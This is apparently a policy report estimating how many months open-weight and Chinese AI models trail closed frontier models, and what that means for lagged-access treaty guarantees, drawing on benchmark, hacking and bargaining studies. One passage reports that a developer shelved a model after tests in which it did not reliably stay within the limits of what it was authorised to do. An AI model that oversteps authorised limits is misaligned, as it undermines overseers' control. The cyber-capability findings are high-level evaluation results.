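| Open against closed, cyber | October 2026 | Epoch AI | A cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Open against closed, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | Epoch AI | 60 photographs | About 7 months |
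| Chinese against American | 2023 to about December 2025 | Epoch AI | Daily average on the ECI, models within one point counted as level | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro against American | April 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks, item response theory | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 against American | June 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks, item response theory | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |

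CAISI named the American models that GLM-5.2 matched but did not state a lag, so the last row counts from those models' release dates.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch found a three-month gap between open and closed models up to October 2025, but a seven-month gap between Chinese and American ones over nearly the same period. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the two gaps differ partly because American companies published weights too. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it scored about the same on Epoch's index as GPT-4o, which was then two months old. Chinese developers were further behind at the time. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release, which is the longest delay in the table.

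Epoch also used a stricter test for China, counting a Chinese model as level with an American one only if it came within one ECI point. The four-month gap for open models in 2026 allows for more uncertainty. Under a stricter test, Epoch puts that gap at six months, which is close to the figure for China.

An estimate for a single date also depends on when models are released. The look-back lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American companies had released better models in the meantime.

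Percentages can make the gap look much smaller than months do. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3 percent in October, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year. He was comparing scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's best model had 83.4. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 28 percent lower.

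Some of that difference is real, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 between the two comparisons. Artificial Analysis had also just added tests on which Chinese models did worse. But a negotiator can't work out from either percentage how many months behind a model is, because that depends on how fast scores rise on the test used.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's estimate of eight months is twice Epoch's estimate for open models in 2026. To reach it, CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, were held out, meaning their questions were not public. The ARC-AGI-2 set consists of abstract puzzles that only a few outside organisations may have seen.

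CAISI ran the model itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark.

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% | 20% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 10% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% | 10% |
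| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | 10% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | 10% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% | 20% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 6.7% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% | 6.7% |

CAISI combined these results using its simpler form of item response theory and converted each model's capability into a chess-style rating, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 rated 1,260, Opus 4.6 rated 999 and V4 Pro rated 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI rated 35 models this way, using 16 benchmarks in all, and placed V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5.

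CAISI's weighting is open to objection. CAISI weighted every field equally and split each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. The last column of the table applies this rule to the nine benchmarks alone. V4 Pro was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on only three of them, but those three account for half the total weight. On the other six, it was within seven points of GPT-5.5, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could fairly conclude that V4 Pro was much less than eight months behind.

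CAISI reasonably answers that the three hard tests are the ones that still separate models. DeepSeek also could not have practised on two of them. But the third, the hacking test, is public, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

The measured gap also depends on which model is evaluated. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but a more capable one may have been available. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 earlier in the same month, and Epoch scored it more than two points higher than V4 Pro, a difference of about two months at the frontier's usual rate of progress.

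The method also doesn't account for price. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. A recipient with a fixed budget could give a cheaper model more attempts at each problem, which would close some of the gap.

CAISI's later results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the eight-month gap is not constant. Z.ai released the model in June 2026, and CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Different tests may partly explain the smaller gap, since CAISI did not list ARC-AGI-2 among its benchmarks this time. CAISI again disagreed with the developer. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on programming, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

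### Public and private benchmarks

CAISI and Epoch could both be measuring correctly if developers' models do better on published tests than on hidden ones. A 2026 blog analysis of 17 benchmarks, based mainly on data Epoch had collected, supports this explanation. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Public benchmarks therefore understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

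The analysts divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached each step. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such comparisons, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks.

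The data have several weaknesses:

- Few benchmarks include every important model. The analysts had to judge whether a missing model would have reached a step first, and they left most of those judgements to Claude Opus 4.7, overruling it in some cases.
- Some of the "private" benchmarks were not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and companies that ran their models on ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles could have seen them. Both would tend to help closed models, so the private gap may be overstated.
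- To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original.

CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro itself and still measured an eight-month gap, which is some evidence that poor hosting does not explain most of the difference. Epoch warns that its four-month figure may be too low.

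The analysts also guess, without direct evidence, that the gap is larger in real work, because large closed developers have more business customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores. This possibility gives a recipient reason to try both models on its own tasks before deciding that the free one is nearly as good.

### Hacking

UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

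The institute then tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. One requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, and V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not led in hacking. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model can also get stuck because it cannot follow a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

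GLM-5.2's short lag may be misleading, because the model it matched dates from February. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave an early indication in July of how long open developers will take to repeat those jumps. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how well models can turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average.

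On the simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Epoch's October estimate of GLM-5.3's lag, six to seven months, is longer than the four months UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. The two organisations used different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap has widened.

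These comparisons also describe closed models in a form most people cannot use, because CAISI, to measure full ability, switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI put around their public models. GLM-5.2, by contrast, refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks in its ordinary form. A security team without a place in one of the American access programmes might therefore get more help from a free model several months behind than from the newest public one.

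Open-weight models are also usually cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

### From internal use to release

All of these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders could test. The internal frontier is further ahead, but outsiders learn how far only when developers disclose something, and developers rarely disclose the same kind of event.

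OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first stage of training on text) in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Seven months is probably an upper limit on how long staff had a useful private model, because OpenAI spent much of that time training it further and testing it. The usual estimate for o1 is about ten months, counted from press reports in November 2023 of a new reasoning method inside OpenAI to the release of o1-preview in September 2024. An early demonstration of a method comes before the finished model, so ten months is also a high estimate.

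The dates for o3 are firmer. According to Epoch's records, OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, just under four months later. OpenAI must have had it in some form before the announcement.

Developers in 2026 released their models in stages. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2026, selected companies got access in early April, and ordinary customers got their first model of that class, Fable 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's staff therefore had a model of this class at least ten weeks before the public did. The selected companies had one about nine weeks before the public, so most of the wait came from the decision to release the model in stages.

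GPT-6 Astra took less time. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached its "critical" level of capability, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began giving a limited set of organisations access, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. OpenAI's staff had been working with Astra for at least four weeks before the first of these releases, and probably longer.

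Some models never reach the public. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after company tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Without a release date, the gap between internal and public models cannot be calculated, and it grows until the developer releases that model or a better one.

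OpenAI also has a mathematics model that outsiders know only by its results. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts written by the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI had already used the model for a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations in September, so it had had the model for at least several weeks. A recipient's mathematicians could read the proofs but could not ask the model to work on their own problems. The model may not be ahead of Astra at other kinds of work, so it is hard to say how far it moves the internal frontier.

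These cases suggest that developers in 2026 typically had a model for at least one to three months before ordinary customers did. Adding the gap of four to eight months between open and closed models would put the open-weight frontier roughly five to eleven months behind the internal one. The upper end could easily be too low, since the calculation leaves out the shelved models.

### Whether the gaps will widen

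Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep the internal gap short. They earn nothing from customers on a model they do not sell. The median leader on Epoch's index keeps its lead for only about seven weeks, so a developer that holds back a new model for two months may find that a rival has already passed it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with crude biology limits instead of waiting for better ones, which shows how much a few weeks can matter to a company.

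Restricted access, however, is likely to widen the gap between internal and public models, mainly in hacking and biology. A developer can now satisfy most customers with a limited version, so it loses less revenue by reserving the full model for approved partners. Letting governments test models first delays public release further. Public models are likely to stay close to the frontier in ordinary office work and programming.

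AI-assisted research could widen the gap between internal and public models across the industry. If a developer's best model speeds up work on the next one, the developer gains from using it before anyone else can. If a private model doubled the pace of research, for example, three months of using it would yield as much progress as a rival without it could make in six. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, although Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Faster research would not translate fully into better models, because experiments also need chips.

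Forecasts for open weights are just as divided. Lea expects Chinese developers to gain more market share as their models improve, and UK AISI found in its tests that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months, from the three to six months that Mozilla estimated in September. American officials have tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American developers have also made it harder to copy their models by distillation.

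The nine-month figure is a press estimate, not a measurement, and DeepSeek is already moving to Chinese-made Huawei chips. But most of the leading open-weight models come from a few companies in one country. If Beijing's draft export rules stopped those companies from publishing their best weights, the open-weight frontier could fall well behind even if Chinese models kept pace with American ones.

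## How fast lagged access loses value

A model that translates customs forms well today will translate them equally well in six months, even if a better model is released. Its absolute value is how useful it is to its users, regardless of which models other people have. A model that helps a company outbid its rivals also has relative value, which depends on the models they use and can shrink within weeks of a new release.

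Access keeps more of its relative value under a rolling lag than after a one-time delivery. A recipient that got one model in January and nothing more would fall further behind the frontier every month. Under a rolling six-month lag, it would keep getting new models and stay roughly six months behind, so its disadvantage would grow only if six months of progress came to matter more.

### Office work with older models

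*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how much a model's age matters in office work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as evaluating a supplier's contract or making presentation slides. Each person was randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 models. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if an experienced grader scored the result at least five out of seven.

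Each year of model progress cut the time people needed by about 8 percent. By that estimate, a worker takes about 4 percent longer on the same task with a model six months behind, and about 9 percent longer with one a year behind. Access to any of the 13 models raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, so for this kind of work, having AI at all matters far more than having the newest model.

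The 8 percent figure could be too high or too low. It is barely statistically significant, and Merali counted people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, which may overstate the yearly gain. But participants used a plain chatbot with few tools. On tasks that involved working in other software, the gain was only 4.8 percent a year, which could be due to chance, but a newer model that can operate the software itself might have done much better.

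The quality of the work did not depend on the model's age. People with AI scored about 4.35 out of seven whether they had a weak model or a strong one. When Merali graded the models' own answers, the score rose by half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above six, so people who used those models were making the answers worse.

An office whose staff rewrite everything the model produces would therefore lose a little time because of a lag, but no quality. A company that hands whole tasks to the model would lose more. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, so a six-month lag would make the company's results about 0.2 points worse.

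In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase in a model's training compute made them 12.3 percent faster. If training compute grows sixfold a year, that increase takes about 15 months, so the two experiments roughly agree. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. A recipient with few experienced specialists may therefore lose more from a lag than a rich country would.

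### Falling prices

A given level of capability also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score from April 2024 to November 2025. On science and mathematics tests, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI had found a much faster fall of 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, and falls of 9- to 900-fold a year across all the milestones it examined.

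Epoch's data start a year earlier, and Epoch compared prices per token. Newer reasoning models use many more tokens for each answer, so Gundlach and colleagues, who counted the tokens, better estimate a customer's bill. At the rates they found, waiting six months would cut the cost of the same capability to between a third and just under half of what it was.

A recipient with a calendar lag might not get that saving. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest part of the fall in price, about threefold a year, to more efficient algorithms, which reach customers mostly through new models. A clause that delays every new model therefore delays the cheaper ones too. OpenAI released the small model GPT-5.4 mini on 17 March 2026. It scored 148.7 on the ECI, slightly below the 150 scored by GPT-5, which was then seven months old. A recipient with a six-month lag would already have had GPT-5 but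 would have waited until September for GPT-5.4 mini. The agreement could avoid this, without reducing the supplier's lead, by exempting any new model that scores no higher than one the recipient already has.

The cost of running the newest models on these benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. A ministry with a fixed budget might choose last year's capability for most of its work even if it had immediate access to the newest models.

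### Bargaining against a stronger model

In a negotiation over price, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a model's value depends on how it compares with the other side's model. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents were given the retail price, but only the seller was given the wholesale cost and only the buyer was given the buyer's budget. Nine models each played both roles, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

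The researchers then compared deals between two DeepSeek-R1 agents with deals in which a weaker model took one side. Weaker sellers got 9.5 percent less on average, and the worst of them, GPT-3.5, got 14 percent less. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more. These are changes in the sale price, so a seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage.

These results reflect the use of a poor model more than a six-month lag. GPT-3.5 was about two years older than R1, and the other weak models were very small. They also made mistakes that better models rarely made. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, exceeded its budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent for R1.

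Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a realistic lag. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude which of their belongings they would sell and what they wanted to buy. Claude agents then traded on their behalf without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People exchanged real goods after only one run, in which everyone had Opus.

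For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the stronger model gained 12 or 13 percent of that price whether it was selling or buying. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

Haiku 4.5 was only 40 days older than Opus 4.5, but Epoch AI scores it 6.8 points lower on the ECI. The frontier takes about six months to gain that much, so Haiku 4.5 was the equivalent of about six months behind in general capability, though a new small model may bargain differently from an old large one.

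Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its results. The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A recipient's companies might therefore lose money through weaker agents for years without complaining, so its government would have to test for the loss.

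This was a friendly market in cheap goods, run by a company that sells the stronger model. Companies negotiating large contracts can compare offers and have people check the terms, which should reduce the effect. A country's loss also depends on whom its companies negotiate with, since two of its own companies using the same lagged model are evenly matched. Suppose its companies buy $100 billion of goods abroad each year, and their agents negotiate $10 billion of that against newer models. Overpaying by 2 percent, as in the first experiment, would cost $200 million a year, and overpaying by 12 percent would cost $1.2 billion.

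### Two months in hacking

UK AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network shows how quickly an older model can lose value relative to a newer one. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

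A small improvement at each step can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. A model with a 95 percent chance of completing each step would complete all 32 steps about 19 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it would succeed about 52 percent of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, but the example shows why an average score can hide the difference between an attack that fails and one that works.

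A recipient with a two-month lag would still have had Opus 4.6 on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Most of the supplier's own citizens would have had the same model, because Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners. A promise to keep the recipient close to the public frontier would not have helped its defenders.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts. The guarantee should therefore promise the same checkpoint that the supplier's own defenders have.

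In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. With a six-month lag, the frontier model could complete tasks 2.4 times as long as those the recipient's model could complete at the faster rate, and 1.7 times as long at the slower rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI did not know whether a faster trend had begun.

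The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results are therefore better evidence about the small, poorly protected organisations that make up much of any economy, and do not show that Mythos could break into a well-run bank.

If attackers use open-weight models that are six to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, defenders with a two-month lag have four to five months to find and fix flaws before attackers catch up. With a six-month lag, they have a month at most.

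Once developers publish a fix, attackers may not need a frontier model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Against such attacks, a recipient would gain more from installing updates faster than from a shorter lag in AI access.

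### The longest lag worth accepting

An access guarantee makes a recipient more capable only if the supplied model is better than its outside option. Let *D* be the number of ECI points by which the recipient's best alternative trails the public frontier. If the frontier gains *r* points a month and the lag is *L* months, then:

- Gain from the guarantee = *D* − *r* × *L*
- Break-even lag = *D* / *r*

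With open-weight models eight points behind the frontier and the frontier gaining 14 points a year, the break-even lag is 6.9 months. Epoch's and CAISI's shorter estimates of the open-weight lag would put the break-even lag at about four or six months.

Comparing the models available on 1 May 2026 gives a similar result. The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table at that date was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 ECI points. The last column of the table below uses the rough rule that each five-point increase in ECI doubles the length of the tasks a model can do.

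| Lag | Best model the recipient would have had | ECI | Compared with Kimi K2.6 | Length of tasks, compared with Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 7.8 points better | 2.9 times |
| 2 months | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 5.0 points better | 2.0 times |
| 4 months | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 2.6 points better | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 1.6 points worse | 0.8 times |

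A six-month lag would have guaranteed the recipient a model slightly worse than one it could download for free. At four months, the advantage over the free model is well within the margin of error. Only the two shorter lags would have clearly benefited the recipient.

The recipient would also want something in return for not building its own models, say at least three points more than its outside option. The longest lag it could accept would then be (8 − 3) / (14 / 12), or about 4.3 months. If the supplier needed two months for patching and testing, they could agree on any lag from two to about four months. If the supplier insisted on five months, it would have to offer something else as well, such as cheap computing capacity.

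At the break-even lag, the guarantee offers little except hosting and support. These have some value to a country with few chips or engineers, but such a country could also pay a hosting company to run an open model. The open model would probably also be cheaper, as UK AISI found in its hacking tests, and the supplier could not withdraw it.

A twelve-month lag would be hard to justify to most recipients. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

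Some recipients have weaker alternatives to guaranteed access. For instance, a government might refuse to use Chinese models, which would rule out most of the best open ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from August 2025, scores 140.8. If that had been the government's only alternative on 1 May 2026, it would have gained from a guarantee with a lag of up to about 16 months. Open models may also be further behind on work that public benchmarks don't cover, and a recipient that mainly does such work could accept a longer lag.

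The treaty's training limit also affects the outside option. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2. A signatory with enough chips and skilled staff could legally train a comparable model under MacAskill's limit, but not under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's.

### If open-weight releases stop or the frontier speeds up

A lag that is barely worth accepting today could become valuable if the outside option gets worse. The table below shows the position after a year, in ECI points, assuming open models start eight points behind the frontier. "Doubles" means the frontier gains 28 points a year instead of 14.

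| What happens during the year | Best open model trails frontier by | Model with six-month lag trails frontier by | Gain from the guarantee | Break-even lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6.9 months |
| Open-weight releases stop | 22 | 7 | 15 | 18.9 months |
| Frontier's pace doubles, open models follow at the same delay | 16 | 14 | 2 | 6.9 months |
| Frontier's pace doubles, open models keep their old pace | 22 | 14 | 8 | 9.4 months |

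If open-weight releases stopped, the break-even lag would grow by a month every month. A recipient that had already secured a six-month lag would be glad to have it, but one still negotiating would have a much weaker position, because even an eighteen-month lag would beat its alternative. A recipient therefore has a reason to sign while free models are good, and a supplier that expects Beijing to restrict exports has a reason to wait.

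If the frontier moved faster and open-weight developers could not keep up, the guarantee would put the recipient eight points ahead of its outside option instead of one, but 14 points behind the supplier instead of seven. By the same rough rule, the frontier model could then do tasks about seven times as long as those the recipient's model could do, up from 2.6 times. The recipient's hospitals would gain more from the agreement, but its exporters and network defenders would face rivals with a much larger advantage.

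Leicht doubts that China will keep publishing strong models once other countries depend on them, and warns that "you can't stockpile AI capability". Downloaded weights are a partial exception, because they keep working as long as the recipient has chips to run them. A recipient could save a copy of the best open model on the day it signs and keep enough computing capacity to run it for essential services. That copy would remain just as capable if the supplier broke the agreement, though it would lose value relative to newer models from the day it was saved.

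## Tying the guarantee to an internal frontier the recipient cannot see

Nobody outside an AI company can reliably tell how good its best unreleased model is. If an access guarantee promised a model within eight ECI points of the supplier's best, the recipient would have to ask the supplier for the best model's score, and the supplier would gain by understating it. Suppose the internal model would score 174 and the supplier reports 169. The supplier then owes the recipient a model scoring 161 instead of 166. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that five-point difference adds more than four months of delay.

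Outsiders can learn about a product on the market from users, researchers, journalists and the developer's competitors. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders have none of these sources for a model used only by staff, so they learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper are concerned with safety regulators, who can at least pass laws that bind the company, which a foreign government usually can't do.

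Even an honest supplier might struggle to identify its best model. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that developers keep retraining on their own code, connect to other systems, and split into variants for different jobs. Such a system may have no version number or first day of use.

### How a supplier could comply and still hold back

If a lag clause counts from general release, a supplier can defeat it without misreporting anything, because it can stop releasing models. Competition discourages this today, but a monopoly such as MacAskill's proposed project would face none, so its recipients would need more protection.

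The supplier can also sell a weaker version and keep the stronger one. Kwon and Casper report that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may also be able to read private code and start training runs. Customers get the same underlying model with refusals, filters and fewer tools. Much of this difference is sensible safety practice, so a recipient would find it hard to prove that a particular restriction was meant to preserve the supplier's lead.

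Splitting one model into several is harder to spot. Suppose a developer trains three specialist models, for programming, mathematics and biology, and each scores 90 in its own field and 50 in the other two. A recipient promised "the best model" gets one of them, which averages about 63 across the three fields. The developer's staff send every task to the right model and get 90 each time. The guarantee would have to cover every model the developer's staff can use.

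Finally, the supplier can call the first months of sales a preview. If the delay is counted from general release, a three-month preview for selected partners makes every other recipient wait three months longer. Negotiators could instead count the delay from the first day anyone outside the company uses the model. But a developer might then decide not to share a model early with hospitals or banks so that they could fix their software, because doing so would start the delay for every recipient.

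### Five possible reference points

Negotiators could tie the guarantee to something other than general release. Each choice gives the supplier a different reason to misbehave.

| Reference point | What the recipient can check | What the supplier must reveal | What the supplier gains by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | The date and the model | Nothing new | Holding back releases, running long previews |
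| First use by the supplier's government | Announced tests and contracts | Dates of military or intelligence use | Hiding that use, or testing models later |
| First internal use | Almost nothing without inspectors | Usage records and the existence of unreleased models | Describing everyday use as research |
| Score from an outside evaluator | The evaluator's result and reputation | Unreleased models, to the evaluator | Hiding the best model, or setting it up badly for the test |
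| Open-weight frontier | Everything, by downloading the models | Nothing | Discouraging open releases |

A recipient that fears the supplying state more than its companies may want the clock to start when that state's government first uses a model. Under the June 2026 executive order, American agencies can have a model for up to 30 days before a developer's other partners, so a clock that started with the agencies would start earlier. But intelligence agencies rarely announce what they use. If safety tests also started the clock, officials would have a reason to delay them, which would make everyone less safe. If only operational use counted, the recipient would have to rely on the date the supplier most wanted to keep secret.

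First internal use comes closest to what a worried recipient wants to know, but verifying it requires the most intrusive checks. Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on frontier AI research, and many would also work here. Inspectors could work full-time inside each company, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They could interview staff, install monitoring software on work computers, and have an AI system read the company's code and report only violations. These checks would expose an American developer's most valuable secrets to people acting for a foreign government.

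Some of Scher's lighter methods might suit a lag clause better, because the recipient needs to know only one thing. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign a statement that no better model had been in use for longer than the agreed limit. A reward for whistleblowers would make a false statement riskier. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

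The parties would still have to define "use". Kwon and Casper suggest a mechanical threshold, such as the total computation a model has spent answering requests. If the threshold were 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and each token took 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, a model would count as in internal use after 25 billion tokens. A thousand employees who each used a million tokens a day would reach that total in 25 days. Models also generate a lot of text during training, so an outside party would have to check which tokens the company left out.

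If an evaluator scored the models, the supplier would not have to show them to the recipient. The evaluator can also keep its test questions secret from the supplier. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that three Google DeepMind researchers describe tests in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and that they expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments. Hiding the questions would stop a supplier from training its public model on them to make the gap look small, but it would not help if the supplier never disclosed its best model.

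Test scores also may not reliably predict how well a model does real work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested. A lag clause requires less of the tests than a safety case does, since it only compares two models on the same tasks, but an internal model built for long research projects could still be further ahead than the tests show.

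The open-weight frontier is the easiest to check, because the recipient can run the models itself. But the recipient cannot tell from it how far ahead the supplier is, and the standard would stop rising if open releases stopped.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Several laws already require some disclosure about internal models, for safety reasons rather than to measure lag. Kwon and Casper compared the rules as they stood in January 2026.

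California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical rules on developers' internal use of their models. Every quarter, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks they see in that use. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law says how much use is extensive. They have to publish a transparency report only when they make the model available to someone else.

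The two laws give officials different ways to find out about a problem. California protects employees who report safety concerns, while New York makes large developers register so officials know whom to ask. Neither state has an independent way to verify the summaries. California may share reports with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but Kwon and Casper don't mention any way for a foreign government to receive them.

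The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by letting the Energy Department ask developers for code, training data and model weights. But the bill's main penalty is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as letting the model out of the developer's custody. The ban would therefore not affect a company that kept its best model to itself. Officials would also have to know that the bill covered the company before they could ask it for anything.

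The EU's AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper think probably includes internal use within the EU. Its code of practice requires signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. But the detailed report on a model's capabilities is due when the developer places it on the market, so for a purely internal system, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. The developer also judges whether a change to a model is big enough to report.

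The EU is a likely recipient as well as a regulator, so it could demand more from developers that want to sell there. Few other recipients have a market large enough to try this.

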